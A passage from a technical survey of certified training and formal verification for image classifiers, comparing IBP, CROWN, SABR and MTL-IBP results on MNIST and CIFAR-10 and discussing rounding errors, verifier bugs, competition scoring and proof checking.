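Training on adversarial examples only partly helps. Tjeng and colleagues found that it left more than four times as many possibly unstable neurons as training for provable bounds. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons in CNN-7 networks by adding random noise to each image 50 times and counting the neurons that switched. Ordinary training left the most unstable neurons. Adversarial training left far fewer, and IBP training left about a third as many as the stronger of the two adversarial methods at radius 0.1. Sampling can miss neurons that rarely switch,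 so the true shares may be higher. On CIFAR-10, even 1% of CNN-7's neurons would be about 2,300, far too many for a search that has to split most of them.

### The worst-case loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's scores are. Classifiers usually use the cross-entropy, which depends only on the margins m_j over the rival classes:

loss = log(1 + Σ e^(−m_j)), summed over all j ≠ y.

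The loss falls toward zero as the margins grow. Adversarial training computes the margins on an image found by an attack. Certified training uses a lower bound on each margin over the whole box, usually from IBP. The loss computed from these bounds is therefore at least as high as the loss on any image in the box.

The table shows the difference for the two-neuron example, treated as a classifier with one rival class.

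| Margin used | Value | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered input | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| Worst input, found by an attack | 0.5 | 0.47 |
| IBP lower bound | −1.5 | 1.70 |

Training can lower the last figure by raising the true margin or by changing the weights so that the intervals become more accurate. The second method makes the finished network easy to verify, but it restricts which functions the network can learn, and this lowers ordinary accuracy.

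### A training run, step by step

Current methods mostly follow the recipe of *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, with small changes:

1. Initialise the network with unusually small random weights.
2. Train for about one epoch, a full pass over the training images, with the ordinary loss. Some MNIST runs skip this step.
3. Raise the radius gradually from 0 to its target. It grows exponentially during the first quarter of this phase and linearly after that. Two extra penalties keep the intervals from widening too fast and balance the active and inactive neurons in each layer.
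4. Continue at the full radius, and reduce the step size of the optimiser twice towards the end.

Step 1 is necessary because IBP multiplies the half-widths of its intervals by the absolute weights. A neuron in CNN-7's second layer has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 inputs. Under a common initialisation for ReLU networks, its absolute weights add up to about 27, so its interval is about 27 times as wide as those of its inputs. A ReLU halves an interval centred on zero, so each layer widens the intervals by a factor of about 13.5. Four such layers would widen them about 33,000 times, and the loss would be useless for training. Absolute weights that add up to about 2 keep the width constant.

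The gradual increase in step 3 has a similar purpose. At a tiny radius, the IBP bounds are close to the true margins, so the network can learn to classify before the bounds dominate the loss. CNN-7 also applies batch normalisation before each ReLU, which rescales a neuron's inputs using their average and spread over a batch of training images. This helps balance active and inactive neurons.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* gives a typical training schedule. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, training lasts 160 epochs. One epoch uses the ordinary loss, and the radius increases over 80 others. At 8/255, training lasts 260 epochs. Training on MNIST lasts 70 epochs, and the radius increases over 20 of them. The final MNIST training radius is larger than the test radius, at 0.2 for tests at 0.1 and 0.4 for tests at 0.3. On a Titan V GPU, a run took about 45 minutes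 for MNIST and just under five hours for CIFAR-10.

### Why the loosest bounds often train best

In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found that IBP is better than CROWN for training, even though CROWN proves far more images safe on ordinary networks. They trained the same small convolutional MNIST network with five kinds of bounds and verified each trained network at radius 0.3 with the bounds it was trained with. Their tightness score measures how many images the bounds prove safe, over a range of radii, on one ordinarily trained network.

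| Bounds used in training | Tightness | Verified accuracy | Continuous loss | Low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% | yes | yes |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% | no | yes |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | 75.4% | no | no |
| DeepZ (same bounds as Fast-Lin) | 3.00 | 69.8% | yes | no |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% | no | no |

hBox, which uses intervals only for unstable neurons, is provably tighter than IBP on every network. The best network for IBP would therefore score at least as well with hBox, and a perfect optimiser would never do worse with the tighter bounds. hBox still came out three points lower, so gradient descent must have failed to find the better weights. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this to two properties of the loss.

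**Continuity.** CROWN's rule for the lower slope makes the bound jump when a parameter crosses a threshold. Suppose a neuron has input z = x + w, where x lies between −1 and 1 and training adjusts w, so z lies between w − 1 and w + 1. When w is just below 0, the rule sets the slope to 0, and the lower bound on the neuron's output is 0. When w rises just above 0, the rule sets the slope to 1, and the bound drops to almost −1. The true minimum is 0 in both cases, and IBP gives that value. Gradient descent follows the gradient at the current w, which doesn't reflect the jump.

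Relaxations differ in sensitivity, which is how their bounds respond to changes in the weights. If all first-layer weights move by an amount δ in a fixed direction, the IBP bounds change piecewise linearly. CROWN and DeepZ use the slope u/(u − l), where l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input, so both the numerator and the denominator depend on δ. Each further layer combines many such fractions. For a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the output bound can be a ratio of polynomials of degree up to 60,000 in the worst case. Such functions can have many local optima in which gradient descent gets stuck.

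The table alone doesn't establish that these properties cause the poor results. A more direct test deliberately loosened IBP's intervals. One version widened every interval by 1.5 on each side before each ReLU. The other widened them by an amount that varied between 0 and 1.5 and jumped back to 0 at regular steps, so its intervals were always at least as tight. With few jumps, the second version trained slightly better than the first, at 79.6% against 77.3%. With a thousand times as many jumps, it fell to 11.3%, roughly what a network would score by calling every image a 1. Discontinuity alone can therefore ruin training, although these jumps were far more regular than CROWN's.

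The pattern has exceptions. CROWN-IBP slightly beat IBP on one fully connected network for pictures of clothing, and the published CROWN-IBP method, which switches to IBP bounds during training, often does better than IBP alone. Attempts to repair the tighter bounds usually damaged another property, and none of the repaired versions beat IBP. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) addresses the problem by smoothing the loss instead of changing the bounds. Mao and colleagues still consider IBP the most effective choice for training.

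### Mixing attacks with bounds

IBP training overestimates the worst-case loss, and adversarial training underestimates it. The most successful methods since 2023 combine the two.

**SABR** runs an attack and then applies IBP to a small box around the adversarial image. The small box has radius λε, with λ between 0 and 1, and lies inside the original box. In the two-neuron example, the attack finds (1, 1). With λ = 0.1, both inputs range from 0.8 to 1, and IBP gives a margin of at least 0.3. The loss is 0.55, slightly above the true worst case of 0.47. With λ = 1, the small box is the same as the original box, and the loss is again 1.70.

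**TAPS** splits the network in two. IBP computes intervals for the first layers, and an attack on the remaining layers then searches these intervals for the values that give the highest loss. The wide intervals overestimate the worst-case loss and the attack may underestimate it, so the two errors partly cancel. STAPS combines TAPS with SABR's small box.

**MTL-IBP** is the simplest. It computes both losses and takes a weighted average:

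loss = (1 − α) × adversarial loss + α × IBP loss.

In the example, α = 0.01 gives 0.49 and α = 0.5 gives 1.09. This α, which some papers call τ, is a fixed weight that the user chooses before training. It is unrelated to the slopes α that α-CROWN optimises during verification.

None of these losses is a guaranteed upper bound on the worst-case loss. This doesn't make the trained network less trustworthy, because any proof of its robustness comes from a sound verifier run after training.

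Raising α in MTL-IBP or λ in SABR generally makes a network easier to verify but lowers its ordinary accuracy. *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* used branch and bound to obtain the following CIFAR-10 results.

| Method | Radius | α or λ | Ordinary accuracy | Verified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 0.003 | 79.86% | 62.43% |
| MTL-IBP | 2/255 | 0.007 | 79.26% | 63.33% |
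| SABR | 2/255 | 0.003 | 81.48% | 60.01% |
| SABR | 2/255 | 0.01 | 79.69% | 63.33% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 0.3 | 57.15% | 33.84% |
| MTL-IBP | 8/255 | 0.5 | 53.35% | 35.44% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.4 | 57.23% | 33.47% |
| SABR | 8/255 | 0.7 | 51.95% | 35.01% |

At 8/255, the higher α in MTL-IBP lowers ordinary accuracy by 3.8 points and raises verified accuracy by 1.6 points. The useful values of α differ by a factor of about 100 between the two radii. At 2/255, a weight below 1% is enough, because branch and bound can make up for loose bounds. Branch and bound can do much less at 8/255, so the network has to be easier to verify. Verified accuracy does not rise indefinitely with α, because too much weight on the bounds also makes the network classify fewer images correctly.

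The attack matters more at a radius of 2/255 than at 8/255. Replacing the adversarial image with the unaltered one and raising α to compensate lowered verified accuracy from 63.24% to 36.09% at 2/255, but only from 35.44% to 33.62% at 8/255. For the 2/255 target, MTL-IBP runs its attack at a radius of 4.2/255, more than twice the target.

Mao and colleagues connect this difference to how strongly training restricts the weights. They compared the width of the IBP intervals with the best possible width. At small radii, the networks with the highest verified accuracy were those whose IBP intervals were furthest from the best possible width. At large radii, the pattern was unclear, and loosening the restriction in the wrong way could lower verified accuracy.

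### Choosing the training method and the verifier together

A network trained with little weight on the bounds needs a strong verifier. The next table, also from *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, shows the verified accuracy of MTL-IBP networks under three verifiers.

| Images and radius | IBP | Better of CROWN and IBP | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 96.67% | 97.17% | 98.38% |
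| MNIST, 0.3 | 92.45% | 92.45% | 93.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 0.00% | 51.35% | 63.24% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 34.64% | 34.64% | 35.44% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, IBP verifies no images, even though the training loss included IBP bounds. At 8/255, its verified accuracy is 0.8 points below that of branch and bound.

The choice of verifier can change which training method looks better. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, retrained published configurations for perturbations of 2/255 and verified them with CROWN alone. The IBP-trained network reached 53.21% certified accuracy and the MTL-IBP network 50.09%. Their adversarial accuracies were 57.50% and 68.76%, so a complete verifier could add at most 4.3 points to the first and 18.7 to the second. Someone who can run only CROWN would verify slightly more images with the IBP-trained network,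 but its ordinary accuracy is almost 13 points lower.

The extra accuracy makes verification slower. Kaulen and colleagues ran α,β-CROWN on full CIFAR-10 test sets using H100 GPUs, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Each figure is an average over several CNN-7 networks.

| Training | Seconds per image, 2/255 | Seconds per image, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 7.4 | 13.7 |
| CROWN-IBP | 27.1 | 9.1 |
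| SABR | 52.0 | 15.5 |
| MTL-IBP | 47.4 | 11.7 |

At 2/255, an MTL-IBP network takes about 130 GPU hours to verify, and an IBP network about 20. Verifying the selected MTL-IBP networks took 1,315 hours in total, while the search for good training settings took 237. Branch and bound is even slower on larger networks and images, which favours a higher α for them.

Comparing candidate networks with CROWN and running branch and bound only on the best one works well at 8/255 but is unreliable at 2/255. At 8/255, the rankings of 12 MTL-IBP networks by CROWN and by branch and bound had a correlation of 0.98. At 2/255, the correlation among ten networks was only 0.33, so selecting with CROWN could easily discard the best network.

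A short branch-and-bound run is a better filter. When Kaulen and colleagues reduced the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, nearly the same networks came out best. The total time fell by a factor of six to seven, from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR, although they describe the saving as more than tenfold.

### What fair comparison changes

Papers on new training methods usually compare their results with figures copied from earlier papers. The older networks were often tuned less, or verified with a weaker verifier or a shorter time limit, so part of the apparent progress does not come from the new method.

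Mao and colleagues reimplemented the main methods in one library, CTBench, with the same network, verifier and tuning effort for each. They also corrected errors in how existing code handled batch normalisation. IBP gained the most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where its verified accuracy rose from a published 52.85% to 55.99%. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the best newer method's lead over IBP shrank from 0.52 to 0.15 points.

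The networks in CTBench also fail on the same images. On MNIST at radius 0.3, the verifier could not prove 452 of the 10,000 test images safe on any of six networks, each trained with a different method. If the failures were independent, the expected number of such images would be zero. Some images therefore seem hard for every current method, and combining several trained networks would add little.

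CTBench still tuned each method towards a single result, mainly high verified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues argue that one result per method can't show which method is better, because every method can give up some ordinary accuracy to gain verified accuracy. They instead look for each method's Pareto front, the networks for which no other is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They use CTRAIN, an open-source library that Kaulen and Hoos released in 2025, which contains the main training methods along with PGD and the fast verifiers from auto_LiRPA. An automatic search tried 300 configurations for each method and radius, and α,β-CROWN then verified a selection of the best.

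The table compares original publications for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 with networks from this search. Each pair gives ordinary and then verified accuracy.

| Method | Original publication | After the search |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 66.84% / 52.85% | 71.40% / 55.54% |
| CROWN-IBP | 71.52% / 53.97% | 76.78% / 59.86% |
| SABR | 79.24% / 62.84% | 81.96% / 64.11% |
| MTL-IBP | 80.11% / 63.24% | 79.95% / 63.99% |

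The older methods gained most, but SABR and MTL-IBP remain clearly ahead at this radius. SABR is the better choice for high ordinary accuracy, while MTL-IBP gives the most proofs by a small margin. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and MNIST at 0.3, the methods are nearly equal, and plain IBP produced some of the best networks. IBP, which needs no attack during training, is a sensible starting point for these larger radii.

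Part of the gain came from settings that earlier work had fixed or dropped. IBP and CROWN-IBP improved when the ordinary loss kept some weight throughout training. The training radius also matters. At 8/255, two MTL-IBP networks had almost the same α, 0.5 and 0.488, but the second was trained with a 10% larger radius, among other differences. Its ordinary accuracy was 3.2 points lower and its verified accuracy one point higher. The search capped α at 0.5, so better values may exist.

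Small differences between methods may be due to chance. Repeated training runs with different random seeds varied by up to half a percentage point, which is more than the gap between several published records. Researchers also commonly tune the training settings on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on held-out training images instead, every front for 2/255 was worse. The published percentages therefore overstate what the same methods would achieve on new images.

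### Other approaches and methods from 2026

Some methods train the network to have fewer unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues added a penalty for neurons whose lower and upper limits have opposite signs. On the three-layer MNIST network at radius 0.1, the penalty reduced the average number of unstable neurons from 278 to 101. Because the penalty depends on limits computed for one radius, it can help less at another.

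*Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that does not need to compute limits. It searches the box for the image on which the neurons behave most differently from how they behave on the original image, then penalises that difference. The paper reports verification speed-ups of up to 450% with little loss of accuracy. Its networks have at most 2.4 million parameters, about a seventh of CNN-7's size on CIFAR-10, so the result may not hold for the networks in the tables above.

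Two papers from 2026 use distillation, in which a network learns from another network that is already trained, called the teacher. De Palma tries to recover some of the accuracy lost in certified training by using teachers that resist attacks. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) takes a similar approach and notes that IBP is still at the core of all recent leading methods. Set-based training, a line of work from 2025, instead propagates tighter shapes than intervals during training, according to *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026).

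## Checking that a verified result is true

The verified accuracies in the last section are reliable only if no counterexample exists for any image that a verifier reports as proved. A reported counterexample is easy to check, but *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs* (Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, 2025) points out that a reported proof usually comes with no evidence. Trusting such a proof means trusting the verifier's code, which is about 20,000 lines or more in leading verifiers.

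A reported proof can be false because the verifier has a bug or because rounding turns a slightly negative bound into a positive one. Even a bound that is correct for the network as a mathematical function may not hold for the program that runs it.

### Rounding and the order of addition

PyTorch computes with 32-bit floating-point numbers by default. Such a number has 24 significant binary digits, so between 2^24 (16,777,216) and 2^25 the available numbers are 2 apart. The computer therefore rounds 2^24 + 1 back to 2^24, and a sum of three terms can depend on their order:

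| Sum, computed from left to right | 32-bit result | 64-bit result |
|---|---|---|
| 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 | 0 | 1 |
| 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 64-bit numbers, the same thing happens at 2^53.

Ordinary classifiers rarely add numbers of such different sizes, so their errors are much smaller. A single 32-bit addition is off by at most about 6 × 10^-8 of its result. A neuron in CNN-7's fully connected layer adds 32,768 products, so its rounding error can reach about 0.2% of the sum of their absolute values. The individual errors mostly cancel, so the actual error is usually far below this limit.

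A verifier makes the same kind of error when it computes bounds. If the exact lower bound on a margin is −0.00001 and rounding turns it into 0.00001, the verifier reports an invalid proof. Branch and bound is more vulnerable to this than a single bound because it stops splitting a subproblem as soon as the bound is positive. A proof with thousands of leaves can have many bounds barely above zero, and an error in any one of them can hide a counterexample.

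### When the deployed network computes differently

The program that runs a network adds the same numbers as the verifier, but often in a different order. A GPU splits a long sum among many threads and then combines the partial results. *TAO* (2025) lists reasons results vary between systems, including this regrouping of sums, the merging of several operations into one, and scheduling differences.

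In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) tested whether verifiers' guarantees hold despite such differences. They altered an MNIST classifier with two convolutional layers so that its answers depended on the precision or the order of the arithmetic. One version classified 98.11% of the test images correctly when PyTorch processed ten images at a time on a GPU, but only 0.11% when it processed them one at a time.

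They then ran eight verifiers (MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN, DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) on the first 100 test images. A verifier that covered every possible deployment would not have proved any of these images safe.

| What the network's answers depend on | Failure seen in a tested environment | Verifiers that still reported images as safe |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | yes | all eight |
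| Order of addition, easy to detect | yes | none |
| Order of addition, harder to detect | yes | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of addition, hardest to detect | no | all eight |

In the precision test, 32-bit β-CROWN missed behaviour that appears only in 64-bit arithmetic, and the 64-bit verifiers missed behaviour that appears only in 32-bit arithmetic. β-CROWN also failed on the two harder order-of-addition networks at both precisions, so raising its precision did not solve the problem. Four verifiers detected the altered behaviour in the "harder to detect" network, but Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because the verifiers' methods do not guarantee that they cover every order of addition. The failure on the "hardest to detect" network is only a gap in the guarantee, because none of the eight environments the researchers tried triggered the altered behaviour.

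These networks were deliberately constructed, so the experiment gives no reason to think that published verified accuracies for normally trained networks are wrong. In an ordinary network, changing the order of addition typically shifts the scores very slightly, which matters only if a margin is close to zero. But Szász and colleagues cite other work from 2025 that produced adversarial inputs simply by reordering operations.

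The result is more serious for someone who receives a network from an untrusted source. A correct proof about the mathematical function does not rule out behaviour that appears only on particular hardware.

### SoundnessBench: counterexamples that attacks miss

Programming errors in a verifier are hard to find on ordinary test problems, because nobody knows the right answer when the verifier reports a proof and attacks find nothing. In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) therefore planted counterexamples in the networks they trained, so any proof reported for these instances must be false.

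They first generated random inputs of 10 to 75 numbers and assigned each to one of two classes. For half of the inputs, they picked a random point near the edge of the box of allowed perturbations and trained the network to misclassify it by a small margin. They also trained the network to resist attacks everywhere else, using the perturbations from the last 300 epochs so that it stayed robust to earlier ones. Finally, they ran strong attacks, including PGD with 1,000 starting points and 5,000 steps, and discarded every counterexample these attacks found.

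This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 networks. Attacks miss them because the misclassified regions are tiny. On one convolutional network with radius 0.5, moving an average of 0.00026 from the counterexample restored the correct classification.

Four verifiers took the test, with a limit of 100 seconds per instance:

- α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each reported false proofs for all ten hidden counterexamples in two networks with average pooling, when they split neurons. When they split the inputs instead, they still reported some.
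- The 2023 version of Marabou reported false proofs for all ten instances on a network with tanh activations and for 19 of 20 on two vision transformers.
- PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou reported none, though neither supported the transformers.

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT came from the same bug in the auto_LiRPA library, which its developers have since fixed. Average pooling replaces each window of values with its average, and auto_LiRPA computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different distance, the bounds were wrong and the library gave no warning. Marabou's developers suspect that its error comes from a problem in how it works with part of the Gurobi solver, but the exact cause is unknown.

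No verifier reported a false proof on the 16 ReLU networks with only convolutional and fully connected layers, which contain 137 of the hidden counterexamples. This is reassuring for the usual MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers, but the evidence is limited because the networks are small and a verifier that runs out of time cannot report a false proof. On ordinary instances of the simplest convolutional design, PyRAT proved 25% and α,β-CROWN 45%, so PyRAT had fewer chances to make a mistake.

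### How the 2026 competition checked answers

A counterexample also needs checking, because rounding can affect whether it is valid. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem. For example, if a pixel equals 0.5 and the radius is 2/255, its highest allowed value is about 0.50784. A network might be safe up to that value but fail at 0.50785. One tool could then prove the property while another refuted it, and the rules could count both as correct.

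In 2026, the organisers allowed no tolerance on the inputs. They ran each submitted image through a fixed version of the program ONNX Runtime on a CPU and sorted the results into three classes:

- If the output violated the property exactly, the counterexample was correct and also proved wrong any tool that had reported the property as proved.
- If the output missed a violation by at most 10^-4, the tool received full points, but the counterexample did not count against other tools.
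- Anything else was incorrect.

For example, a margin of 0.00005 in the reference run falls into the second class. The check still depends on the software, because a different version might compute −0.00001 for the same image. Using a fixed version makes the competition's verdict reproducible but doesn't remove this dependence.

The organisers published one count per tool for "incorrect results (or missing CE)", where CE stands for counterexample. The breakdown of these counts comes from the penalties on each benchmark in the regular track.

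| Tool | Count | Where the penalties occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on sentence classification, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | all on encoded logical formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on distorted MNIST digits, 3 on aircraft control |
| SobolBox | 2 | both on image generation |
| CORA | 1 | encoded logical formulas |
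| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

These counts include faulty or missing counterexamples as well as false proofs, and the published totals do not separate the two. Agate's developer, for instance, reports that a late programming error made its counterexamples invalid. SobolBox searches for the extremes of the output by sampling and reports "unsat" if it finds no violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", so the 204 instances SobolBox reported as proved were not proved in the usual sense.

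Only Agate received penalties on the five image-classification benchmarks discussed earlier (CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet, CORA, VGG16 and Challenging Certified Training). The lack of penalties for other tools does not show that all their proofs were correct, because of how the competition detects errors.

### Why comparing tools misses errors

When two tools disagree, the competition requires the one reporting a counterexample to prove it. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. On hard instances, there may be no counterexample, or every attack may miss it. The organisers are only now considering using known answers as the ground truth for benchmarks such as the encoded logical formulas.

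In the 2023 competition, Marabou reported proofs for every instance of a vision transformer benchmark on which no participant found a counterexample. Zhou, Shen and colleagues recount that these results later turned out to be unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT's 200 proofs on the vision transformer benchmark in 2026 may well be correct, but the lack of a contradicting result is weak evidence for them.

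Agreement between tools is also weaker evidence when they share code. α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all rely on auto_LiRPA, and the pooling error caused both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT to give wrong results. Several verifiers also depend on Gurobi. Often only one tool finishes the hardest proofs, so there is no second result to compare. On CIFAR-100, α,β-CROWN proved 127 instances and PyRAT 88, so at least 39 of α,β-CROWN's proofs had no confirmation from PyRAT.

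### Remedies for rounding errors

Directed rounding protects a verifier's results from its own rounding errors. After every operation, the program rounds lower limits down and upper limits up. In 32-bit arithmetic, 2^24 + 1 becomes the interval from 2^24 to 2^24 + 2, and subtracting 2^24 leaves [0, 2], which contains the exact answer, 1. GPUs can round in either direction, but the standard library routines for matrix products and convolutions don't support choosing the direction, so a verifier needs its own GPU code. GPUPoly uses such code, and its coefficients take up twice the memory as a result.

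Directed rounding is guaranteed to bound the deployed network's output only if the verifier follows the same order of operations. For example, evaluating 2^24 − 2^24 + 1 from left to right gives the interval [1, 1], which excludes the 0 that a deployed program might compute in a different order. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds are valid for a deterministic deployment if they use its order and precision. If the order is unknown, the bounds can exclude the network's actual output, and sorting the terms by size does not prevent this. The network's operator can make the order predictable by fixing the hardware, software and batch size, but *TAO* reports that systems with fully reproducible arithmetic lose performance and take considerable engineering work.

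Rechecking in 64-bit arithmetic is easier. It makes individual rounding errors about 500 million times smaller, and α,β-CROWN supports it. The bounds and coefficients take twice as much memory. The slowdown depends on the card, since peak speed falls to half the 32-bit rate on an A100 but to 1/64 on an RTX 3090. Rechecking only the images whose lowest bound is close to zero therefore makes sense.

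A verifier can also use a safety margin, for example by splitting until every lower bound exceeds 0.001 instead of 0. This creates some extra subproblems but leaves room for small differences in the deployed network's scores. The margin makes the result rigorous only if someone has proved that the combined error stays below 0.001. PyRAT's developers claim that it is sound under floating-point arithmetic on the CPU, but it ran on a GPU machine in 2026.

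### A second verifier

Running a second verifier can catch programming errors in the first. The two should share as little code as possible, so PyRAT is a better check on α,β-CROWN than NeuralSAT is.

Checking a random sample takes less computation than checking every proof. If the second tool confirms all 100 proofs in a random sample, the share of all proofs it would fail to confirm is below about 3% with 95% confidence. Timeouts weaken this test because they tend to leave out the hardest proofs. Proofs that time out should count as unconfirmed, and the report should state how many there were.

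### Proofs that another program can check

The most thorough remedy is for the verifier to write down its proof so that a much simpler program can check it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains that only the checker then has to be correct, and that it is small enough to verify.

For a proof by branch and bound, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer record the activation pattern of every leaf. The two-neuron example needs three lines:

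1. h₁ is inactive.
2. h₁ is active and h₂ is active.
3. h₁ is active and h₂ is inactive.

The proof checker APTPchecker first confirms that the leaves form a complete tree, so that no case is missing. For each leaf, it then adds the activation pattern to the equations of the network and uses Gurobi to check whether a counterexample is still possible. If Gurobi rules out a counterexample in every leaf, the checker accepts the proof. The check does not depend on how the verifier chose its splits, slopes or multipliers, so the same format works for different verifiers.

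The checker has 800 lines of code. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer extended two verifiers to write proofs it can check, and tested it on 400 problems from 16 networks with up to several thousand neurons. It was much faster than earlier proof checkers. It still relies on Gurobi's answers being correct, and they suggest using several solvers to guard against Gurobi's errors. It also checks the network as a mathematical function, so it cannot detect differences between that function and the deployed network.

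Scale is the main difficulty. A GPU verifier is fast because it avoids solving a linear program for each subproblem, but the checker has to solve those programs. On the Wide network, the α-CROWN verifier of 2020 opened about 53,000 subproblems per property, roughly half of them leaves. At seven seconds per leaf, the rate of the older verifier BaBSR, checking one property would take about two days on a CPU core. Many cores can share the work because the leaves are independent, but there may be much more work on larger networks such as CNN-7, which has more than 30 times as many ReLUs as Wide.

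Since 2022, Marabou has produced proofs that can be checked without a solver. Each leaf has a list of multipliers, and the checker only needs to combine linear equations with them to reach a contradiction. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) notes that if numerical instability leads to a false result, this check fails and the user receives a warning. In *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2025) present a checker for these proofs that is itself formally proved correct.

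These proofs use a lot of memory, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) adds that some verifiers must switch off optimisations to produce them. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) reports average reductions of 37% to 82% in proof size and 30% to 88% in checking time. Such savings are probably limited, because if every true property had a short proof, NP would equal coNP, which most researchers doubt. Ladner and colleagues describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

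### Checklist for a reported verified accuracy

Most published results come without checkable proofs. The following checks take little time compared with the original verification:

- Confirm that the radius applies to pixels between 0 and 1. If the software first divides pixel values by 0.25, a radius of 2/255 on the rescaled values is only 0.5/255 on the original image.
- Check that the percentage refers to all test images, with misclassified images and timeouts counted as not verified, and that each proof covers all nine rival classes.
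- Ask for the result on every image, not just the total. Verified accuracy must not exceed adversarial accuracy, and no image may have both a proof and a valid counterexample.
- Run a strong attack on the images reported as proved. A single success reveals an error.
- Rerun the reported counterexamples in the deployed program, with no tolerance on the inputs.
- Note the exact version of the verifier and its libraries, and look for known errors that affect the network's layers. An old result for a network with average pooling, for example, may depend on the auto_LiRPA error.
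- Find out whether "proved" means a proof, or only that sampling found no violation.
- Ask which precision the verifier used and how close its lowest bounds came to zero. Recheck the closest cases in 64-bit arithmetic.
- Compare the scores of the verified file and the deployed program on the test set, using the batch size and hardware of the deployment.
- Have a verifier with separate code check a random sample of the proofs, including some that took a long time.
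- If the network comes from an untrusted source, do not rely on the proof alone, even if every other check succeeds.

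## Verified accuracy and radii reached on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Early verified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was low. The network that Tjeng and colleagues verified at radius 8/255 classified only 27% of unaltered images correctly. On MNIST at radius 0.1, one of their networks had an exact robust accuracy of 95.62%. Both networks were trained with an early method by Wong and Kolter.

### The record at each radius

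The table shows CIFAR-10 results over time. Each pair gives ordinary accuracy, then verified accuracy. The figures up to 2024 are published results that Kaulen and colleagues list.

| Year | Training method | Verifier | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | CROWN-IBP | fast bounds only | 71.52% / 53.97% | 46.29% / 33.38% |
| 2021 | IBP with short warmup | fast bounds only | 66.84% / 52.85% | 48.94% / 34.97% |
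| 2023 | SABR | MN-BaB | 79.24% / 62.84% | 52.38% / 35.13% |
| 2023 | MTL-IBP | OVAL | 80.11% / 63.24% | 53.35% / 35.44% |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP, retuned in CTBench | MN-BaB | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| 2026 | AD-CERT | α,β-CROWN | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% |
| 2026 | MTL-IBP, competition networks | α,β-CROWN | 83.54% / 66.04% | 57.19% / 35.49% |

AD-CERT is the distillation method of *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The last row contains two CNN-7 networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained for the 2026 competition. Ladner and colleagues report the networks' results.

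Progress at 2/255 has been slower than the table suggests. COLT (Balunović and Vechev, *Adversarial Training and Provable Defenses*, 2020) had already reached 60.5% verified and 78.4% ordinary accuracy. Since then, the best verified accuracy has risen by about one percentage point a year. Ordinary accuracy has risen by about as much, so the gain in verified accuracy did not come with more mistakes on unaltered images.

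At 8/255, the best verified accuracy of a ReLU network rose from 34.97% in 2021 to 35.84% in 2026. That is 87 more test images, and retraining with a different random seed can shift a result by half a percentage point. Most of the progress at this radius has been in losing less ordinary accuracy. The competition network classifies 57.19% of the images correctly, compared with 48.94% for the IBP network of 2021, and slightly more of its images are verified. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that performance at large radii has stalled and recommend that research concentrate there.

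On MNIST, the methods are almost level.

| Year | Training method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | IBP, retuned in CTBench | 98.87% / 98.26% | 98.54% / 93.80% |
| 2024 | MTL-IBP, retuned in CTBench | 99.18% / 98.37% | 98.74% / 93.90% |
| 2024 | TAPS or STAPS, whichever proved more | 99.16% / 98.52% | 98.56% / 93.95% |
| 2026 | IBP, tuned by Kaulen and colleagues | | 98.52% / 94.00% |
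| 2026 | AD-CERT | 99.25% / 98.53% | 98.85% / 93.98% |

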